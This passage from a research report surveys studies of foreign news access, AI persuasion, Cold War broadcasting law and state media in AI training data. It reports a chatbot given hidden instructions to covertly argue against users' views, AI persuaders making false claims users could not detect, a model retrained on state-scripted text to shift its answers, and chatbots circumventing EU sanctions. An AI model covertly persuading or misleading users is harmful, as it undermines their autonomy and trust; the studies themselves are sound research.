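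A few minutes a week is little, but the students had read more during the four months of encouragement. Chen and Yang found broad and lasting changes in their knowledge, beliefs and plans. The students became more pessimistic about the economy, more sceptical of the government and more likely to plan to leave China, according to the American Economic Association, which published the study. Lantern reports that access and encouragement together moved the median student from the 47th to the 56th percentile across all the outcomes measured. The news therefore had a considerable effect on those who read it, but few would have read it without the encouragement.

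The students also passed on a little of what they learned. Chen and Yang put the weak demand and limited sharing into a simple model and concluded that China's censorship could survive even if many more citizens gained access to the open internet. In their model, the information would reach the few who wanted it and spread slowly from there.

Students in Beijing are better educated than most Chinese people, so demand elsewhere could be even lower. But roughly a quarter of Soviet adults listened to Western radio every week in the 1980s, despite the jamming. Domestic media may partly explain the difference. Soviet listeners had dull domestic programmes, while the students had a Chinese internet full of entertainment, shopping and news. Western radio could also broadcast news between songs, whereas the students had to decide to open a foreign news site.

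The experiment suggests that unblocking a service does not by itself change people's opinions. Blocking can still be useful to a government. By keeping foreign news slightly inconvenient to reach, the Chinese authorities prevented students from forming a habit of following it, even though these students valued it once they had the habit.

### AI against expert persuaders

Chatbots could change how people encounter political information because they answer questions and respond to objections. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how persuasive such conversations can be. Their four experiments in Britain included 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also funded the study.

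In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged typed messages for about 14 minutes with either an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which, and rated the statement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows how far the human persuaders moved people's ratings compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved them.

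| Human persuaders | Effect (points) | AI's advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the human persuaders except the randomly chosen workers could win up to £1,000 if they were among the top performers. The debaters chose the issues and did an average of eight hours of paid research. For the coached round, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Once Hackenburg and colleagues allowed for chance, no human persuader did better than the average AI result.

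The AI's advantage probably came from the amount of information it supplied. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the human and AI groups, the groups that made more claims changed more minds.

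Inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones, and participants were almost completely unable to tell when a partner had made things up. This part of the evidence is correlational because the researchers did not randomly assign true and false claims. Still, it gives little reason to expect users to notice if a foreign government supplied a chatbot with misleading material.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity some of a £1 bonus. The AI increased donations by 21.3 pence on average and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

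Most of the change in attitudes did not last. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues again contacted people from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

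A paid 14-minute conversation guarantees exposure and a good deal of attention, so the study measures the effect in the formula but not demand. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that these conditions would be hard to reproduce outside a paid study.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had spent four weeks getting used to it, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups and paid them to have at least ten conversations a week for eight more weeks.

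One group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The chatbot was told to do this only when the subject fitted naturally, such as in conversations about jobs or personal finances. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of basic income, while everyone else chatted about something unrelated.

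The eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. Velez and colleagues also calculated that support for a payment of $1,500 a month changed by about 1 percentage point with hidden argument and 21 points with the open conversation. The 1-point figure has an uncertainty range from −1.6 to 3.7, so it can't be distinguished from no effect on its own. The broader three-question measure gives better evidence of a small effect.

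Part of the explanation is that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the hidden-argument group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added an economic news story and conversation suggestions to everyone's home screen, which raised that share to 60% by the end. Even so, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations. It would have had even fewer chances to bring up other political subjects, such as immigration, which made up 0.3% of conversations, or abortion, which made up 0.04%.

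Low exposure does not fully explain the small effect. Assignment to the group raised the share of people who received the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on those people, only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The hidden arguments were short, with a median of 54 words in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received more than twice as many arguments as those who gave it the fewest openings, but they were no more persuaded.

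Timing also makes hidden persuasion look somewhat weaker in this comparison than it was. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, when it was strongest, but some people in the hidden-persuasion group had seen their last argument weeks earlier. Among people who had a suitable conversation in the 24 hours before the final survey, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations, almost three times the overall effect but still far below 0.36. This figure is only suggestive because those people selected themselves. In a separate test, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which argued for a positive view of it. The effect was 0.168 at first and 0.101 three weeks later.

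People in the hidden-argument group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them. They were also slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it, though they did not use it noticeably less during the study. A company or government would have to care about this mild annoyance if its users could easily switch to another chatbot, but might not if they had no alternative.

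Velez and colleagues acknowledge that a determined company could do more than they did, by training the model itself to be persuasive or having it draw on slanted sources. Their hidden instruction was deliberately restrained and concerned a single policy. Their participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which may have made them more cautious than ordinary users.

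### A foreign state's chatbot, used by choice

The Beijing and American experiments both show that people can be persuaded by information they rarely encounter in ordinary life. Chen and Yang had to pay students to read foreign news, and Velez and colleagues had to redesign their home screen to bring up the topic of basic income. Radio Liberty's listeners, by contrast, had chosen a political station and often struggled to hear it. Studies that guarantee people's attention can therefore greatly overstate a foreign source's effect on people who are free to ignore it.

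None of these researchers tested a chatbot that a foreign state had shaped and that people had chosen to use for years. Hackenburg and colleagues followed people for months, but each person had only one or a few conversations. Velez and colleagues studied repeated use, but only for eight weeks and with a chatbot built by American academics. Small effects could add up over several years or fade between conversations, as most of AI's effect did in Britain. Users might also trust a system less if they knew which government had influenced it.

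A state can also influence people through what a chatbot leaves out. Velez and colleagues gave their chatbot a position to argue, and users could notice the argument. Users are much less likely to notice when an answer omits an event or a criticism. To measure the effect of such omissions, researchers would have to test what users know as well as which side they take, and compare them with similar people who used a different system.

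Sudden blocks could provide some of the missing evidence. Italians lost access to ChatGPT for about four weeks in the spring of 2023, after the country's data-protection authority objected to how the service handled personal data. An interruption like this can help researchers study how people get around a block or how their work suffers, but it is too short to reveal much about political opinions. In a longer block, the people who found a way around it would be self-selected, like the radio listeners who searched for an unjammed frequency at night.

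A better test would copy the Beijing experiment. Researchers would offer randomly chosen people free use of a foreign chatbot and follow them for several years. They would also need to ask how satisfied people were with their lives and their own government. Most people would probably use the chatbot for work, study and entertainment, and if it made their lives easier, they might become more content with their government, as East Germans who watched West German television did.

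## Legal texts: treaties, UN votes and rulings on foreign broadcasts

For decades, diplomats argued over whether a state may broadcast to another country's people without permission, and whether that country may jam the broadcasts. They had no good evidence that the broadcasts changed anyone's mind. Telecommunication treaties prohibited jamming fairly clearly, but the texts on the right to broadcast conflicted with each other. No international body could enforce any of these texts against a government that refused to comply.

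### The rule against harmful interference

Western governments' best legal argument against jamming came from the rules that forbid radio stations to disrupt one another. The 1947 International Telecommunication Convention obliged members to run all their stations without causing harmful interference to other members' radio services, and Article 35 of the 1973 convention repeated the rule. The treaty definition of harmful interference, given in the law review comment *Jamming the Stations* (Schenone, 1984), covers any emission that "seriously degrades, obstructs or repeatedly interrupts" a radio service operating under the Radio Regulations, the technical rules annexed to the convention.

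The Soviet Union and the United States had both ratified the 1947 convention. The rule protected a station on a properly registered frequency whatever it broadcast, including lies. But the station had to follow the Radio Regulations itself, so the United States weakened its position by using a Soviet long-wave frequency in Munich.

Western governments also relied on Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948), which gives everyone the right to seek and receive information "through any media and regardless of frontiers". The article described free flow exactly, but the Declaration is not a treaty, and the Soviet bloc abstained when it was adopted. Schenone suggests that it has become binding through custom, citing a 1980 American appeals court decision. That case was about torture, which almost every government condemns in principle, so it gives much less support to a right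 to foreign radio.

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty in force since 1976, requires the states that joined it to respect the right to receive information, including from abroad. It permits restrictions that are set out in law and necessary for purposes such as national security and public order, and its Article 20 requires states to prohibit war propaganda. The Soviet Union, the main jamming state, was bound by the Covenant for about the last 12 of its 40 years of jamming. The United States, the main broadcasting state, did not join until 1992.

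### Sovereignty and hostile broadcasts

Soviet-bloc governments relied on non-intervention, the principle that one state may not interfere in another's internal affairs. The UN General Assembly's *Freedom of information* (1950) contains the minutes of a UN committee meeting on 17 November 1950 where they argued their case. The Soviet delegate, Roshchin, accused VOA and the BBC of waging "psychological war" and said all nations had to protect their people from it. He complained that VOA had reported a fall in Soviet national income when official statistics showed a rise of 17%.

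Poland's delegate, Michałowski, claimed a sovereign right to keep out such broadcasts, just as a country could keep out smuggled opium or pornography. He pointed out that the draft covenant on human rights already allowed limits on information to protect national security and public order. He also had a personal grievance, because one station had announced that his government had recalled and executed him.

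Michałowski's legal argument was better than Roshchin's, because the final Covenant kept a similar clause. But the clause allows only necessary restrictions, and the Soviet Union was jamming entire stations, whatever they broadcast. Chile's delegate made this point when he said the jammers were blocking even objective reports of the UN's work. The selective jamming the Soviets tried from 1959 would have been easier to defend.

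The American delegate, Edith Sampson, said that the New York Times printed Radio Moscow's schedule and frequencies. She also claimed, without giving figures, that the jamming network cost more than all of America's international broadcasting. Britain's Lord MacDonald said that every radio had a switch for people who disliked a programme. Azkoul, the Lebanese delegate, went furthest and defended an "inalienable right to hear lies and judge them". He said that Soviet listeners could compare what they heard about their country with their own lives, and that their government could always reply.

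Azkoul's argument is weaker for news about distant places, which listeners can't check for themselves. He partly conceded this when he said he would understand Soviet anxiety if VOA were misrepresenting the Soviet Union to people in Lebanon and Moscow had no way to answer.

Governments claimed the power to stop foreign messages long before the Cold War. *The Cycles of Global Telecommunication Censorship and Surveillance* (Penney, 2015) describes how Britain used the 1875 telegraph treaty during the Boer War to block coded telegrams between Europe and South Africa, despite French and German protests. In 1903, governments agreed to give notice when they stopped telegrams, unless notice would endanger state security. A year later, the British War Office recommended treating every wartime stoppage as a danger to security, which left the new rule with almost no effect.

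Schenone argues that sovereignty applies better to aircraft than to radio, because pilots can avoid crossing a border but broadcasters can't keep their signals from crossing one. This is a reasonable defence of accidental spillover but a poor one of Radio Free Europe, which deliberately targeted particular countries. Schenone's stronger objection is that jamming signals also cross borders, so a state that jams in the name of sovereignty may violate its neighbours' sovereignty.

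### The 1950 resolution

The UN General Assembly condemned jamming on 14 December 1950 in resolution 424 (V), which passed by 49 votes to 5, according to its voting record. The record does not list countries, but the five opposing votes match the size of the Soviet bloc at the time (the Soviet Union, Ukraine, Byelorussia, Poland and Czechoslovakia). Some accounts date the condemnation to 1972, perhaps through confusion with that year's resolution on satellite television.

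The UN General Assembly condemned jamming as a denial of people's right to be fully informed, and invited governments to stop, in a resolution published in *Resoluciones aprobadas sobre la base de los informes de la Tercera Comision* (1950). The resolution also invited all governments to refrain from broadcasts that unfairly attacked or slandered other peoples, and to report facts truthfully and objectively. It names no jamming state because most members of the UN's Economic and Social Council had objected to an earlier draft that named the Soviet Union. The resolution was a recommendation and created no treaty obligation for broadcasters or jammers.

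The clause on slander, which asked broadcasters to restrain themselves, was a compromise. According to the US State Department's *Freedom of Information* (1950), a position paper for the American delegation, Arab, Indian and several Latin American delegates thought the original draft one-sided. The United States accepted their amendment to win as large a majority as possible. It voted against a Lebanese amendment that asked governments to prevent the spread of false or distorted reports, because a government might read it as permission to jam any foreign broadcast it considered false.

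The position paper also stated that the Soviet delegations had not specifically defended jamming. This was unfair to Michałowski, who had claimed a right to repel hostile broadcasts but avoided describing the method.

The West also used Soviet language against Moscow. Soviet diplomats often cited a unanimous 1947 resolution against war propaganda. The UN General Assembly's *Condemnation of propaganda against peace* (1950), resolution 381 (V), expanded the idea of propaganda against peace to include isolating people from the outside world by keeping international news from them, so both sides could now accuse each other of the same offence.

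### Geneva and Helsinki

The main treaty on broadcast content, the 1936 Geneva convention on broadcasting and peace, is older than the Cold War. It requires governments to stop transmissions from their territory that incite people in another member state to disturb its internal order or security. They must also prevent broadcasts that incite war, and statements that harm international understanding and that the people responsible know or should know are false.

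The convention supported the Soviet view that a state could be responsible for what it broadcast to foreigners. But it placed the duty on the sending country and gave the receiving country no right to jam. The United States never joined, so the convention did not bind VOA or Radio Free Europe. Britain did join, which left the BBC more exposed to complaints.

The UN General Assembly tried to combine the two positions in *International Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace* (1954), which requested a protocol with new articles against both slanderous broadcasts and jamming. No such protocol took effect. In the 1980s the Soviet Union and several allies joined the 1936 convention, while Britain, France, the Netherlands and Australia withdrew. By then, governments on both sides evidently thought the convention's content rules favoured Moscow.

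In the 1975 Helsinki accords, the 35 participating states noted the growth of radio broadcasting and hoped that it would continue, "so as to meet the interest of mutual understanding among peoples". American officials read this as support for more broadcasting and therefore as an argument against jamming. Soviet officials replied that the passage did not protect hostile programmes, because these did nothing for mutual understanding. The American reading fits the wording better, because the passage welcomes the growth of broadcasting and nowhere mentions blocking it. But a hope in a non-binding document was weak support for either side, and Schenone concludes that the accords did not resolve the dispute over jamming.

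### Prior consent for satellite television

Satellites made the dispute more urgent because they could send television directly to homes in another country. Penney notes that the traditional claim to sovereignty over airspace did not help much, because satellites orbit far above it.

In August 1972 the Soviet Union proposed a treaty based on prior consent, meaning that a sender would need a state's agreement before broadcasting to its population. The draft would also have banned content including war propaganda and interference in a state's internal affairs. It would have let a state that received illegal broadcasts act against them in its own territory and in outer space, which could have meant jamming them or even attacking a satellite.

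That November, the General Assembly voted 102 to 1 to begin work on principles for satellite television, with only the United States opposed. UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, adopted a declaration the same month that called for prior agreements between states. Many governments that had no interest in defending Soviet jamming still worried about foreign companies dominating their television.

Ten years later, the UN General Assembly adopted the *Principles Governing the Use by States of Artificial Earth Satellites* (resolution 37/92, 1982). A state that plans to provide or authorize a television service for another country must notify the receiving state without delay and promptly consult it if asked. The service may begin only after these steps and "on the basis of agreements and/or arrangements" that comply with the principles and the rules of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU),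 the UN agency that administers the radio treaties.

By requiring an agreement, the resolution gives the receiving state something close to a veto, though it never uses the word "consent". It also holds states responsible for private broadcasters under their jurisdiction. Only ITU rules apply to unavoidable overspill, the part of a satellite's signal that lands outside its intended area. The resolution directs states to settle disputes peacefully and does not include the Soviet draft's right to act against a satellite.

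The UN General Assembly passed the principles by 107 votes to 13, with 13 abstentions. The opponents were the United States, Britain, West Germany, Japan, Israel, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Denmark, Norway and Iceland. Most feared that prior consent would let governments censor foreign television. Canada and Sweden had spent years promoting a compromise but abstained.

The Americans also objected to the procedure. In the UN General Assembly's *Summary Record of the 19th Meeting* (1982), their delegate warned that adopting rules on outer space by majority vote, without the agreement of the countries that operated there, would be "a grave mistake". Ecuador's delegate supported prior consultation, saying that freedom of information could not mean saturating captive audiences whose only option was to turn off the receiver. In 1950, Lord MacDonald had presented British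 listeners' ability to switch off their sets as a sufficient remedy, but many developing countries did not consider it sufficient.

The principles had little direct effect because they were not binding and most of the countries likely to provide the satellites had voted against them. A 1971 ITU rule had more effect. It required satellite operators to reduce their signals over other countries as far as practicable unless those countries had agreed. A plan adopted in 1977 then gave most countries outside the Americas their own television channels and coverage areas. These measures achieved some of what prior consent was meant to achieve, without requiring anyone to judge the content of programmes.

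Commercial satellites soon broadcast across borders anyway. In 1989, European governments agreed on a convention that guaranteed reception of one another's channels if the programmes met shared standards. In Asia, the satellite service STAR TV began reaching dozens of countries in 1991. China and Iran responded by restricting private dishes, which was more practical than asking a foreign broadcaster to honour a UN resolution.

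### Complaints without penalties

Governments could report interference to the International Frequency Registration Board, the ITU body that recorded which stations used which frequencies, but the board could not punish anyone. In a 1957 dispute over a frequency, the Soviet Union claimed to have used it since 1933 and the United States since 1953. According to Schenone, the board never resolved the case because of politics.

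Publicizing the jamming may have worked better. In 1984, Western governments persuaded an ITU conference to have the board monitor jamming, and in reports from 1985 to 1987 the board located about 100 sources, mostly in the Soviet bloc. Penney thinks that smaller countries cut back partly because of the damage to their reputations. Poland had stopped by 1987. But East-West relations were also improving, and Moscow's own reduction that year followed a plan to concentrate its equipment on fewer stations, so it's unclear from the timing alone how much the monitoring contributed.

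Disputes between the United States and Cuba exposed problems with both countries' positions on foreign broadcasts. Penney describes an anti-Castro broadcaster who called himself Comandante David and claimed to be speaking from Cuba. In 1980, after Castro complained, American regulators traced the signal to a house in the Miami area, and US marshals raided it twice. The United States was willing to silence an unlicensed station on its own territory while it defended the free flow of information abroad.

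In August 1982, Cuba jammed five American commercial stations, including one in Des Moines, Iowa, that gave farmers their morning news and weather. Schenone describes the jamming as retaliation for a new station that Congress was considering for Cuban listeners, later named Radio Martí. Article 35 clearly prohibited the jamming, because the five stations had nothing to do with the proposed broadcasts and were following the rules.

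Cuba had a better case against TV Martí, which the United States began transmitting in 1990 from a balloon above the Florida Keys. Under the Radio Regulations, stations on most frequencies below 5.06 or above 41 megahertz should use no more power than they need for good national service. The rule covers medium wave and television but exempts most shortwave, the usual means of reaching foreign audiences. The frequency board found that TV Martí broke the rules. Cuba jammed the broadcasts, and few Cubans ever saw them.

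From 2003 the United States also transmitted TV Martí from aircraft. The Radio Regulations prohibit broadcasting from ships and aircraft "outside national territories", a rule aimed mainly at pirate radio. The United States could argue that this did not apply to a plane in American airspace. In 2007 an ITU conference concluded that an airborne station that transmits only to another country, without that country's agreement, does not comply with the regulations. The American flights nevertheless continued for several more years.

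### American law on receiving propaganda

American courts judged restrictions on foreign information by the rights of the person receiving it. Under a 1962 law, the Post Office held unsealed mail from abroad that officials classed as "communist political propaganda" and delivered it only if the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont, an American writer and pamphlet publisher, sued after the Post Office held a copy of the Peking Review, a Chinese government magazine.

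In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the law for violating the First Amendment. Lamont could have received the magazine by returning a card. But the justices thought that many people, especially those in government jobs, would be afraid to tell officials they wanted communist literature, so a small administrative burden could deter readers almost as well as a ban.

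The decision protects people in the United States from their own government, but it does not give foreign governments a right to reach Americans. It also allows officials to identify foreign material as foreign. In *Meese v. Keene* (1987), the Court upheld a law that classed certain foreign films as "political propaganda" and required a notice about their source. The films in that case were Canadian and dealt with nuclear war and acid rain.

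### Starlink in Iran

A current dispute at the ITU concerns Starlink, the satellite internet service owned by the American company SpaceX. Unlike a shortwave set or television dish, a Starlink terminal transmits as well as receives. Article 18 of the Radio Regulations requires private transmitters to have a government licence, and Iran has not authorized the terminals that people use there.

Iran's complaint first came before the ITU's Radio Regulations Board in March 2023, according to the ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services*. Iran complained mainly about Norway, which had registered Starlink's frequencies, but also about the United States. By October the Board was asking both governments for "immediate action to disable" the terminals, de Selding reported in *International regulators ask US, Norway to 'immediately disable' Starlink service in Iran*.

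Norway and the United States replied that Iran had supplied no evidence of particular terminals. Norway also relayed Starlink's explanation that it could not practically check whether every terminal had been taken into a country where it was not authorized. The Board did not accept this, noting that Starlink had recently located and disabled more than 2,500 illegal terminals in another area. It argued that governments and operators must use whatever means they have. Norway refused to force its operator to act without an explicit rule, and the Board conceded that the rule was only implied.

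In March 2026 the Board found that Norway had not complied with its obligations. It strongly urged both governments to have the terminals disabled, but concluded that it had no power to suspend the satellites' frequencies. The United States maintained that the Board was exceeding its mandate. The Board decided to take the problem of unauthorized terminals to the next World Radiocommunication Conference, in 2027, where governments can change the rules.

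Iran filed another complaint that June (ITU, *Submission by the Administration of the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2026). On 4 October it summoned Norway's ambassador, according to Iranian state media (PressTV, *Iran summons Norwegian envoy over US weaponization of Starlink for subversion*, 2026). *Iran's War on Starlink Has Entered a New Phase* (Hakamian, 2026), published on an Iranian opposition group's website, confirms the summons. More than three and a half years after the case began, Iran was still trying to get Norway to act.

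Iran has used interference as well as diplomacy. *Iran says Starlink would be a legitimate target* (APA, 2026), an Azerbaijani news agency report, quotes the secretary of Iran's Supreme Council of Cyberspace as saying that Iran disrupted Starlink in January. Iran could argue that the rule against harmful interference does not protect unlicensed terminals, because it covers only services that follow the Radio Regulations. That defence would fail if the disruption affected licensed users in neighbouring countries.

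The telecommunication rules that favoured Western broadcasters during the Cold War favour Iran in this case. Iran didn't need to show that anything people read or watched through Starlink was harmful, because the Board was considering whether the terminals had permission to transmit.

### What the rules leave open for software

Most of these rules apply to radio signals or to the people who broadcast them. A government that orders internet providers to block a foreign AI service emits no radio signal, so the ban on harmful interference does not apply. The 1950 condemnation concerns radio reception, and resolution 37/92 covers only television sent directly by satellite. Neither covers downloading an open-weight model or collecting foreign articles as training data.

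The 1936 convention also fits AI services poorly. Its test is whether the people responsible for a broadcast knew or should have known that a statement was false. An editor can know this about a programme, but usually nobody at an AI company reads an answer before the user does, so the test would be hard to apply even if a court treated the answer as a broadcast.

Satellite internet brings only the connection back under the ITU's rules. A government can object to an unlicensed terminal in someone's home. If the same person reaches the same AI service through a licensed domestic provider, the government has no grounds under the Radio Regulations to complain about the answers.

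Human rights law applies more broadly, because the right to receive information covers any media. It could plausibly protect a person who asks a foreign chatbot a question or downloads a model. Under the Covenant, a government that blocked either would have to show that the restriction was set by law and necessary for a permitted purpose. But the right does not clearly oblige a foreign company to offer its service in a particular country, or that company's government to allow this.

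## Audits of AI answers: how state media reach foreign users

The rules on jamming and satellite television do not stop a government's news from reaching foreign readers through AI answers. Researchers have good evidence that widely used models learned from state media and that such text can change a model's answers. They agree much less about how often ordinary users encounter state media content in those answers, because the published rates depend heavily on what the testers asked.

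State media content can enter an AI answer through training data or through retrieval. Retrieval usually leaves a link that an auditor can count, but researchers need an experiment or a statistical comparison to detect the influence of training text. Most tests by campaign groups and think tanks count links, so they show little about what a model learned in training.

### Chinese state media in training data

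The most thorough study of training data is *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, May 2026). The paper consists of six studies, five of them about China, where the government writes or selects much of the news.

The researchers began with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed central government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They looked for long matching passages in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the total and 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, between 3% and 24% matched, depending on the name. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so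 most of the text had spread elsewhere on the web.

Companies don't publish the training data of their commercial models, so the second study tested whether the models had memorized phrases from the state-coordinated articles. The researchers took 20-word phrases typical of those articles, gave models the first ten words and checked whether they supplied the rest. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web. The phrases were therefore probably in the models' training data.

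Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes answers by further training the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. They used up to 64,000 Chinese documents of one of three kinds: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or random web text. They then compared the retrained and original models' answers to 144 questions about China. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the retrained model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The other documents also made the answers more favourable, but by less. When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democracy.

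This third study tests causation, because the researchers varied only the training text. The comparison with other state-controlled news suggests that the government's wording has an effect beyond the choice of subject. However, Llama 2's earlier training included little Chinese, which probably made it easier to influence than a large commercial model. Developers also mix such articles into a vast amount of other text. The researchers repeated the experiment with the later Llama 3.1, but acknowledge that they can't know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training.

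The fourth study asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions unrelated to China. When an AI model judged the answers, the figure was 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for the larger GPT-4o. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet scored 68.8% and the larger Claude Opus 88.2%, so larger models were, if anything, more affected. A fifth study found the same pattern with questions from real users.

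These audits show that the language of a question changes the answer, but they can't show on their own that state media are the reason. Even without official instruction, Chinese writers might describe China more favorably than English-language writers do, and developers may train their models differently in each language. State media are still a likely part of the explanation, because scripted news had a stronger effect than ordinary Chinese web text in the Llama experiment.

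The last study compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the national language than in English. There was little difference, or a slight one in the other direction, where the press was freest. This is only a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways that could affect what people write online. The researchers repeated the memory test, the language audit and the country comparison with newer models and found the same patterns.

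The Chinese officials who scripted these articles were writing for readers at home, unlike Radio Moscow's editors, who knew which foreigners they were addressing. Waight and colleagues think the influence on foreign models has so far been indirect and unintentional. People who ask an American model questions in Chinese are the most exposed to it. Many of them presumably live abroad, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in mainland China.

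### State media from 136 countries

A much larger collection became available in October 2026. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles in 114 languages from FineWeb, another public source of training text. Removing repeat copies from successive web crawls would leave about 58 million. The researchers used ratings from the State Media Monitor database to separate editorially independent broadcasters, such as the BBC, from controlled ones, such as Russia's RT.

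State media, whether controlled or not, made up less than 1% of all English pages from 2013 to 2025. Controlled outlets' share of those state media pages rose from 39% to 93%, so they supplied less than 0.39% of all English pages in 2013 and less than 0.93% in 2025.

| Share of all English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All state media | 0.36% | 0.19% |
| Controlled outlets | 0.14% | 0.18% |
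| Independent outlets | 0.22% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets had only a slightly larger share in 2025 than in 2013, while independent outlets had almost disappeared. Li and colleagues found that the number of controlled pages more than doubled around 2016, but they attribute the sharp change from late 2024 to publishers blocking web crawlers.

The result also depends on which outlets count as controlled. The researchers applied the 2025 ratings to every year, and those ratings moved the parent agency of VOA and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty from independent to controlled. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share still rises from 33% to 82%. Under the 2025 ratings, the American stations have about 9.2 million English pages in the collection, more than the 8.3 million from all of Russia's state media.

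State media supply a larger share of web pages in languages with little other text online. Their share is 17.8% in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen and 7.8% in Belarusian, but only 1.0% in Russian and 0.2% in Chinese. The Chinese figure is far below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX, because Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own sites. If 12% of the matching documents in CulturaX came from known government or news sites, those documents also made up about 0.2% of its Chinese text. The two collections differ, but the figures suggest that counting by web address misses most of the state's text.

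Li and colleagues also ran a retrieval experiment in which they gave four models state media articles about 251 disputed territories, such as Crimea, and asked which country each territory belonged to. They wrote the 720 queries in the languages of the countries that claim the territories. In one version, the models received articles only from the country whose language the query used, such as Russian articles for a query in Russian. In another, they received articles from all the claimants.

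When models retrieved a country's state media, their answers moved towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest with articles in English, which governments publish largely for foreigners. When two of the models, Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R, drew on one country's English-language articles at a time, their answers agreed with Wikipedia more than twice as often in the controlling country's language as in the languages of the other claimants. Answers were more consistent across languages when the models received articles from every side.

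This experiment also tests cause and effect, because the researchers changed only the articles. But they supplied only state media, whereas an ordinary search returns a mixture of sources, and they used models from 2024. They also measured accuracy by agreement with Wikipedia, which gave Wikipedia articles an advantage as a source. It is therefore unsurprising that state media lowered the score in 8 of 16 comparisons and raised it in only two.

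### The EU's ban on RT and Sputnik

Western governments mostly left communist stations alone during the Cold War. But in March 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the European Union banned RT and Sputnik from broadcasting in its member states, including online. It later added other Russian outlets. According to the fact-checking organization Science Feedback, the European Commission clarified in May 2024 that search engines and content-sharing platforms may not make the banned outlets' material available to people in the EU.

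People could get around the EU's ban on Russian state media well before chatbots became a concern. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation, identified 58 web domains linked to 26 sanctioned entities and tested whether the three largest internet providers in each of six member states blocked them. Its report, *Auditing the EU's ban of Russian state media 3 years on* (2025), says people could easily open the sites in the "overwhelming majority" of cases. RT and Sputnik also put identical copies of their sites on unblocked domains and used proxy accounts on social media, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Catch Me If EU Can*. These mirror sites work much like a broadcaster's extra frequencies, since the authorities have to find and block each one.

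In June and August 2026 Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom organization, asked six chatbots for news from RT, Sputnik and other sanctioned outlets. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok supplied full summaries with headlines, links and quotations, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). They did not always mention the sanctions, and Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026) adds that they sometimes supplied the content even after opening web pages that mentioned the sanctions. Gemini, from Google, and Vibe, from the French company Mistral, resisted at first but complied when RSF repeated the request. Only Meta AI refused every time, citing the sanctions.

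RSF concluded that the sanctions were failing. According to Blick's *ChatGPT et d'autres IA ignorent les sanctions contre Moscou* (2026), it asked the Commission to investigate whether OpenAI was neglecting its duty to prevent systemic risks of disinformation, and to begin infringement proceedings over the other chatbots. OpenAI said it took the findings seriously and would examine the evidence more closely.

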